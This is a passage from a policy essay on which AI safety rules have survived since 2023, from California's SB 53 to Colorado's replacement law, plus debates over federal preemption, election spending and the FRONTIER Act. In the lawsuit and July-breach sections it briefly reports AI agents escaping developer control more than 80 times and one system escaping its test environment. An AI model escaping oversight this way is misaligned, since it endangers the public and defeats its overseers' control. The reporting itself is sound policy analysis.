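The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including regular tests of whether they could survive a recession. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to keep for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. The Senate passed the change 67 to 31, with support from both parties. The change freed about two dozen banks from some or all of the stricter rules.

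Silicon Valley Bank had lobbied for a higher threshold. Its chief executive told a Senate committee in 2015 that banks like his did not threaten the financial system. By the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets, much of it in long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

People disagree about how much the 2018 law contributed. In its own review, published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, who had acted too slowly. It also found that its response to the law, together with a change in supervisory policy, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. Defenders of the law reply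 that the Federal Reserve could have kept stricter rules for a bank of this size, and that its supervisors already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. The official recession tests at the time also assumed falling interest rates, so an extra test might have missed the problem.

Wilson's theory would predict this change. Ten years after the financial crisis, the banks were still paying for the rules every year, while the public had largely stopped thinking about them. But Congress kept the strict rules for the largest banks and relaxed them for medium-sized ones, which could present themselves as local lenders caught by a law meant for Wall Street. Even Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the 2010 law is named after, thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. By 2018, however, he was a director of Signature Bank, which also benefited from the change and failed two days after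 Silicon Valley Bank.

So the narrower part of the law lasted longer, and a bank that Congress had moved out of the strictest group then caused a crisis. AI laws could follow the same course if the number of developers above 10²⁶ operations grows as quickly as Epoch AI projects. Companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold would gain the most from raising it, and they would win legislators' sympathy more easily than OpenAI or Google.

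### Firms with a reason to object

Preventing an AI catastrophe protects everyone, but nobody receives that protection the way a farmer receives a relief payment. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that publicity alone might not win voters' support for it, since voters ignored even collective relief. Gilens and colleagues' results are more hopeful, at least if voters hear what a politician has done. Neither study involved a rule like the Illinois audit, whose cost falls mainly on companies.

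Broad rules can benefit people directly, but they also give more firms a reason to object. Suppose a rule on automated hiring costs 100,000 employers $2,000 each, or $200 million in total. No employer would hire a lobbyist over $2,000, but many already belong to a chamber of commerce that has lobbyists, and every legislator has some of these employers as constituents. The audit in the earlier example costs eight developers a total of $80 million, and most legislators have no frontier developer in their district.

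A rule that reaches into ordinary workplaces is also easier to mock. DeLong reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator, got into more trouble over a rule on split toilet seats and a booklet warning farmers about slipping on manure than over any of its more important work. The Texas bill that might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement could have caused similar trouble. Frontier rules are duller, so few voters will ever have reason to mock one.

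Regulators may defend frontier rules even if the public has never heard of them. Wilson observed that officials care most about avoiding an obvious catastrophe. DeLong explains that for the Food and Drug Administration, this catastrophe is approving a drug that turns out to be harmful, rather than letting patients die while they wait for a good one. An agency that oversees frontier developers would have a similarly clear disaster to fear, so its staff might resist weaker rules.

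Neglect is more dangerous to a program that needs new funding than to a law, which stays in force until a majority votes to change it. Most of the disaster preparedness spending that voters ignored needed new funding from Congress, so it could shrink without anyone voting to end it. Spending per person, excluding grants to fire departments, fell from $1.41 in the three years before the 1988 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, apparently because the government's attention had moved to terrorism. A body like Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on public money, is therefore more vulnerable to neglect than the Illinois audit, which developers pay for and opponents would have to repeal or override.

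## Which AI safety rules have lasted since 2023

Only one of the measures in this table, a voluntary pledge on deepfakes in elections, ended because nobody renewed it. People in power dropped, blocked or postponed the others that ended or stalled. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are all still law, but only California's has taken effect.

| Rule | Who must act | Who bears the cost | What the public would notice | Position in early December 2026 |
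|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Developers of the largest models; federal agencies | Developers and taxpayers | Little | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | A few developers | Developers | Little | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | A few developers | Developers | Documents on company websites | In force since January 2026 |
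| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | A few developers | Developers, including the state's costs | Documents on company websites | Starts in January 2027, after amendments |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | A few developers | Developers, including the state's costs | Audit summaries on company websites | Starts in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Many developers and deployers | Those firms | Notices and a way to challenge decisions | The legislature delayed it, then replaced it before it began |
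| Colorado's replacement, 2026 | Many developers and deployers, including small businesses | Those firms | Notices, explanations and human review | Starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Model developers, with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models | Developers | Little | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Many developers and deployers | Those organisations | Some notices and human oversight | The EU postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
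| Chatbot laws in California and New York | Chatbot operators | Operators | Warnings, crisis referrals and, in California, time limits | Early laws in force; stricter ones for children start in 2027 |
| AI Elections Accord, 2024 | Companies that signed | Those companies | Labels on some AI content | Expired at the end of 2024 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | One developer | Anthropic | Nothing | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |

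### An order and two promises

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both frontier developers and everyday uses of AI. It required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also told federal agencies to work on AI in hiring, housing and healthcare. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress. Because he revoked both parts at once, the repeal doesn't show which was more vulnerable.

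The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, lasted longer than the order. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the center's new tasks included protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. Its staff could keep testing models, but the government they worked for had different aims.

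Promises are even easier to abandon. In the AI Elections Accord of February 2024, leading AI companies pledged to develop tools for detecting AI-generated content and to assess their models for risks to elections. Kraus found no effort to replace the accord after it expired.

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in 2023, to pause development if its safeguards did not keep pace with the dangers of its models. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that pauses alone falls behind those that continue, so the pledge became harder to keep as competition grew.

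A law that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, but current frontier laws would not have preserved the pledge. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop its most demanding promise without any change to the statute.

### Three state laws and a bill that died in Utah

SB 53 became law a year after SB 1047 was vetoed, partly because it required less. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, and its headline says the law traded away safety and liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for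 Washington to agree on them. Anthropic also liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has already set up the administration for it. It opened a registration portal in November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help review companies' safety frameworks. Staff at the new unit and research centre may defend the law even if voters ignore it.

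Voters will find New York's frontier AI law easy to ignore. Companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Members of the public can, however, report suspected incidents themselves. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) says that Governor Kathy Hochul is already considering a wider law that might require emergency shutdown mechanisms, although the current law hasn't taken effect.

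In Utah, a narrow bill failed even though it included child protection. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably reach. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had opposed the White House on the bill but still went on to beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though the primary wasn't a referendum on AI. Keith reports that Fiefia will bring the bill back.

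### What California used against OpenAI

A law can remain in force without being used much. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still be relevant to the case.

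California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state accuses it of withholding details. SB 53's incident reports go to a different state office and cover only serious cases, which may be why prosecutors still had to ask OpenAI about the incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

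The fines look small for a company of OpenAI's size. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fine would be $200,000 per defendant. The court could count many more violations if it treated each misled customer separately. But the state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct and an order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and those could cost far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

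Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. General laws therefore provide some protection against both frontier and everyday harms, and would remain if a legislature repealed its AI statutes. But prosecutors usually sue only after something has gone wrong.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the most ambitious American attempt at broad protection. It covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and similar matters. Firms that made or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Firms that used them also had to run risk management programmes and complete yearly impact assessments.

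Governor Jared Polis signed the law but soon joined the industry in saying it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. By then Polis had supported a federal freeze on state AI laws that would have stopped Colorado from enforcing the law.

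xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law would force it to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit Colorado's views on fairness, in breach of its right to free speech. It also argued that the state was regulating conduct outside its borders, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It objected that the law made companies guard against unintended discriminatory effects while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity, as CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* explains.

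Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The suit may have hurried the legislature, but businesses and Polis himself had complained about the law two years earlier, and a bipartisan committee had already recommended changes. The original sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored the replacement and conceded that the first law had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). In July, seven weeks after Colorado had replaced the 2024 act, the Federal Trade Commission still used it as its example of a state law that federal rules might override.

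Suppose a Denver employer uses software to rank applicants, and the ranking strongly influences whom it hires. Under the new law, the employer must tell applicants that software will be involved. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role. The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong personal data and can seek a review by a trained person who can overrule the software. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but applicants cannot sue under the law, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

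Much of what Colorado dropped was work that applicants would never have seen, such as impact assessments and risk management programmes. It kept notices and a way to challenge decisions, which are visible to applicants. That fits the idea that visible protections last longer, but notices are also cheaper than assessments, so the legislature may have kept what businesses minded least.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that many firms will keep formal controls anyway, because they will have to explain individual decisions and can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination to others. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision, and finding out whether software rejects older applicants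 more often requires comparing thousands. Under the new law, employers no longer have to make that comparison in an impact assessment.

### Europe's two timetables

The EU postponed its rules on uses of AI but kept its rules on models. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were delayed by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same package added a specific protection that people can easily understand, a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

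The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties had nearly failed before the Act passed. France had proposed adding such models to the draft, but within about 18 months it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Kraus connects that reversal with Mistral, a French AI start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. A single promising firm can therefore win powerful allies against a narrow rule, though the EU still adopted this one.

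In early 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for another broad protection, a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected. Much of the argument in the Senate concerned children. Republican senators Ted Cruz, who supported the moratorium, and Marsha Blackburn, who criticized it, negotiated a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, fearing that the condition would still leave children exposed.

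On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That vote exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium had already lost and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republican leaders tried again in November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). That month the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, a figure that depended on the association's own assumptions. Congress passed its annual defence bill in December without the override.

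Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws, and told officials to draft a recommendation for Congress on a single national framework. The order criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name, but it also targeted laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. A company could make the same argument against SB 53.

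Opposition again came from both parties. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) lists Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, among the critics. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called the order unenforceable. DeSantis argued that an executive order couldn't block states. A year later, no federal statute had blocked them either.

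The order directed officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws or most state rules on data centres and on how states buy and use AI. These exemptions applied to the recommendation to Congress, not to the lawsuits. However, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, stressed that the administration would leave child-safety laws alone. Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, called the exemptions hollow.

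Protection for children has limits even where politicians promise it. That same month, a House subcommittee approved 18 bills on children's online safety. Many Democrats opposed the broadest bills because these would have overridden stronger state laws, Lau and colleagues report. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Such a ban protects adults as well as children, so the administration could treat it as something other than a child-safety law.

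States have kept adding protections for children besides Adam's Law. New York already required companion chatbots to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. In October 2026, Governor Hochul signed a law restricting emotionally manipulative or sycophantic responses to minors. It takes effect in June 2027.

### Rival explanations

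Frontier laws have so far lasted better than broad duties on deployers, and child protection has done better than either. But counting only the laws that passed makes narrow rules look more durable than they are. Of seven narrow measures, four are law today, namely the three state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The other three are the reporting duty in Biden's order, SB 1047 and Utah's HB 286. Some broad rules have also succeeded. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it.

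Wilson's theory that organised groups resist costs would explain why Colorado and the EU retreated from rules that covered so many firms. Colorado's replacement law fits the theory less well. It passed with broad support from both parties, even though it removed the exemption for small businesses and, Mondaq reports, applies to more financial and healthcare organisations. It also excludes many routine uses, so the total number of firms covered may have fallen. Still, businesses seem to have cared at least as much about lighter duties as about how many firms had to perform them.

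Unfinished technical standards caused much of the European delay. The high-risk rules depended on standards for how a company should show, for example, that its hiring software was accurate enough. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline, and the Commission gave this as a main reason for postponing the rules. Developers of general-purpose models could instead follow a code of practice that was ready in July 2025. Guidance is probably easier to write for a few similar companies than for makers of medical devices, hiring tools and lending software. Missing standards are a weaker excuse for Colorado's delay, because its 2024 law gave some legal protection to firms that followed existing frameworks for managing AI risk.

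Industry consent also helps, but companies are more likely to consent when a law requires little of them. Anthropic supported SB 53 after the legislature had chosen disclosure over liability, so it is hard to separate the effect of its support from the effect of the light duties. Consent isn't essential, since Illinois passed its audit requirement despite heavy lobbying. Light duties can't explain why child protection rules have succeeded, because California's chatbot rules became stricter within a year and OpenAI supported the stricter version.

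Whether a law lasts may depend more on its subject than on how many firms it covers. Colorado's act dealt with discrimination, which the Trump administration associates with left-wing politics. A broad law against AI fraud might have met less resistance in Washington. Chatbot laws protect children, whose parents can testify, so it is hard to tell whether child-safety rules last because families can see them or because few politicians want to oppose children's safety. Testing this would require a child-safety rule that parents couldn't see, and none of the rules here fits that description.

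A rule's legal form also affects whether it lasts. Biden's order and the companies' promises fell most easily because a single president or company could end them. Undoing the state laws takes a legislature, a court or Congress. Comparing SB 53 with Anthropic's pledge therefore shows more about how statutes differ from promises than about how narrow rules differ from broad ones.

There has also been little time for the frontier laws to be weakened or repealed. SB 53 is 14 months old, and Colorado's 2024 act was still intact at that age but was first delayed a month later. Colorado and the EU both retreated before their broad duties took effect, when firms had spent little on complying and nobody had yet gained protections they could lose. New York's and Illinois's laws are still at that stage.

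Three state laws are too few to establish why they have lasted. Even if each had a 30% chance of being repealed by now, and the outcomes were independent, all three would survive about a third of the time. The outcomes aren't independent, because the laws share much of their wording and a single federal statute could override them all. The three laws are also unrepresentative. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and most of those never drew a presidential order or a lawsuit from xAI.

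A better comparison begins on 1 January 2027, when New York's and Illinois's frontier laws and Colorado's new law on automated decisions all take effect. Legislators will hear from a handful of developers about the frontier laws and from thousands of firms about Colorado's. Colorado residents will also start receiving notices and explanations under their state's law, so legislators there may for the first time hear from people who want to keep it.

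## Whether to join frontier rules with protections people notice

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, two days after those three state laws take effect. Supporters of a federal frontier law therefore have to choose their allies before they can learn anything from the comparison. Some want to campaign alongside parents, trade unions and defenders of state powers, and back broader bills in return for their votes. Others want to keep frontier safety separate and make a deal with the industry.

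### Allies or a deal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group with ties to the political funding network Public First, belongs to a broad coalition that fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. The coalition includes child safety groups, labour unions and populists from both parties, according to Leicht's July 2026 essay *The Flood*.

The argument for such a coalition starts from the AI safety movement's political weakness. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have their own power. He argues that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that those who take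 part will shape the law. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction, but he would run "full speed ahead" towards people concerned about their children or a nearby data centre.

According to Leicht, the coalition also expects state laws and rising public concern to keep improving the terms on offer, so it thinks it should defeat weak federal deals quickly and wait for a better one. State powers matter to this plan because each new state law gives the industry another reason to want a deal.

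In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written well before the midterms, Leicht agrees that public anger about AI will grow but expects it to help other causes. Suppose a child safety bill includes a clause on frontier audits and is two votes short. If two senators offer their votes in return for dropping the clause, the parents' groups have every reason to accept. Leicht adds that the industry can't easily use its money to stop a popular bill but can use it to remove a clause that few voters care about. Parents' groups might stop inviting frontier advocates to meetings if the advocates' presence attracted hostile lobbyists.

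Frontier advocates also lack successes that the public can observe. Many causes gain support when a danger becomes visible, as opponents of nuclear power did after the Three Mile Island accident. But Leicht points out in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". He also warns that frontier advocates who support a broad state bill will share the blame when one of its provisions drives out start-ups.

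Leicht would instead trade preemption of some state AI laws for a narrow but strong federal frontier law, with at least light testing before release or some regulation of developers as companies. Frontier advocates would have to leave everyday harms out of the bill, or the industry would lose interest.

He also wants donors to fund many separate safety groups, including some that appeal to national security hawks, left-wing populists or supporters of free markets. Opponents could not then attack AI safety as a single faction, and politicians of any kind could find a group to work with. Having many groups would make a deal easier to start, because some group would probably support it, but could make it harder to complete, because others would campaign against it.

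### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which was close to the trade Leicht wanted. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Developers would also have had to hire licensed private organisations to judge whether their plans reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That judgement goes further than the Illinois audit, which mostly checks whether a company followed its own plan.

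The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up from $15 million, although Congress would still have had to provide the money. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI, and their attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

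Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would have displaced at least in part. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other requires large AI services to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. The draft would have given up watermarking, which people might notice, in exchange for several protections they probably wouldn't.

ARI responded with an advertising campaign against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, reports that the ads left out its safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelit vigil for dead children. An ad about auditing standards would presumably have moved fewer people. That helps explain why the coalition wants broader causes and why Leicht fears those causes will displace frontier safety.

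The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Co-chair Valerie Foushee was among the candidates who benefited most from Public First's spending, but this doesn't show that the money influenced the commission. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, as Broadband Breakfast reports. They included Utah's Doug Fiefia, who told a panel in December that three years is "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith.

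Others had different objections. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists industry groups among the opponents, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a White House sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but wanted Congress to pass a similar bill with narrower preemption.

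The bill had so many opponents that it is hard to say how much difference ARI's campaign made. Leicht thought the bill was unlikely to pass anyway. He worries more that other politicians will see what happened to Trahan and avoid proposing compromises.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It kept the frontier rules and left out the draft's sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Leicht had expected a broad bill to lose its frontier provisions first. But he had in mind a child safety or jobs bill with frontier rules attached, whereas frontier rules were this bill's main purpose.

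The bill would apply its duties in tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A frontier developer would need an annual audit if, over three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue. At $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, it would also need continuous assessment by a licensed organisation. The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, but because the bill also tests revenue, a laboratory with no sales would escape the audit. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could be renewed if the danger continued.

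According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July bill won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had worried about state laws on privacy and child safety, by narrowing preemption to frontier rules. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is less favorable. Still, the terms had improved in seven weeks, as the coalition had hoped.

The July breach may have helped too. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's news that an AI system had escaped its developer's test environment as a reason for the bill. Leicht had doubted that such warnings would be enough to produce frontier rules. But the breach didn't add Houchin's vote, because she had already supported the June draft, though it did give her a better argument for the bill.

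Narrow bills, like broad ones, can evidently lose clauses. The draft protected whistleblowers across the AI industry, but the FRONTIER Act does not, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. An employee could report an incident confidentially to the government but would have no protection under the bill against being fired for it.

The same commentary warns that the bill might displace state laws even if a court later struck down the federal duties meant to replace them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state law and a federal law each have an independent 70% chance of lasting ten years. If both are in force, the chance that at least one lasts is 91%. If the federal law permanently displaces the state law, the chance is 70%. Having both helps less if one ruling, for example on free speech, could end them together.

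Trahan's revision of 19 November would solve part of this problem by overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. But Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and that Trahan might proceed without him.

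Losing him would matter because the July bill had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In June the two authors had argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. The revision also gives the industry less reason to support the bill. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the December panel that companies want a consistent national approach. A federal minimum would leave them facing stricter rules in some states.

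Waiting has so far led to better terms but not to a federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Illinois's audit requirement shows that a legislature can go further, but a president who opposes binding rules can veto a federal bill.

### The votes in the new Congress

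A federal law on frontier AI will need Republican votes even though Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to vote yes even if every Democrat did. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. With every Democrat in favor, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

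Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the 2025 deal on the moratorium, has tried to combine a national standard with protection that is easy to understand. The full name of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The bill would also require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. A parent could understand that duty more easily than an audit of catastrophic risk, but the duty would cover far more products and so might attract more opponents.

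On the same day as Trahan's revision, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a second bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Public First had supported Maloy's campaign, so it has at least one Republican ally in Congress willing to put her name on AI safety legislation. Getting other Republicans to support a full bill once its costs are clear will be harder.

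Measures that address voters' more immediate worries are already advancing separately from frontier rules. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits that would also direct energy regulators to protect electricity customers from data centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The vote fits Leicht's view that popular AI measures don't need frontier advocates. But many senators may have cared more about the permits, and the bill still has to pass.

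Wiblin would begin with measures that both parties already like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft. He thinks whistleblower protection and incident reporting might also win very large majorities. If he is right, some frontier rules could pass without help from parents' groups or unions, although these might be the least demanding rules.

Even the coalition's donors don't always ask for a broad law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a funder of Public First, outlined his own proposals on 30 November. They include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. None of the proposals the article lists concerns children, jobs or electricity bills. Greg Casar,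 a Democratic representative from Texas, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Some left-wing allies may therefore reject a narrow law as too weak.

### What the election money bought

Public First and its rival, Leading the Future, together spent more than $117 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit, which used Public First's own count of its spending. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants lighter federal regulation.

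| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races still undecided at the time |
| Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate and Public First's 59% are hard to interpret as measures of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If 38 of its 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning anyway and the other ten had an even chance, about 42 would have won without its money. Public First's results are hard to interpret because Democrats did well everywhere. To measure influence, a researcher would have to compare the candidates with similar ones whom neither group supported.

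Winners may not act as their donors hope, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's broad one. Both had strong views on AI before the group helped them, so its money may have affected who sits in Congress more than what those people believe.

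Bores, the architect of New York's frontier law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan to Micah Lasher in June. His defeat is Leading the Future's best-known success, but Leicht says Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start. The result therefore doesn't prove that the $8 million spent attacking Bores outweighed the $15 million spent supporting him.

The victory may also have cost Leading the Future money. After protests from OpenAI employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Leicht, however, thinks primary fights like this one make candidates reluctant to discuss AI at all, and that giving more money to the same few groups will provoke more spending against them.

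In his essay on preemption, he predicted that safety donors could not match Leading the Future's money or reach. Public First spent more in the end, but Leading the Future backed nearly three times as many candidates. Backing more candidates could still help to block a bill, since 41 senators are enough to sustain a filibuster.

### When visible protection pays for itself

None of this shows whether visible protections would help a frontier law last, but the earlier budget example shows how much they would need to help. In the case where frontier harm starts at 6,000 and everyday harm at 300, the funder did best by spending all 100 units at the frontier, assuming that nobody would repeal the programme.

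Suppose repeal would restore all the harm. The comparison then takes three steps:

1. With all 100 units at the frontier, 792.5 of the original 6,300 units of harm remain, so the programme prevents 5,507.5.
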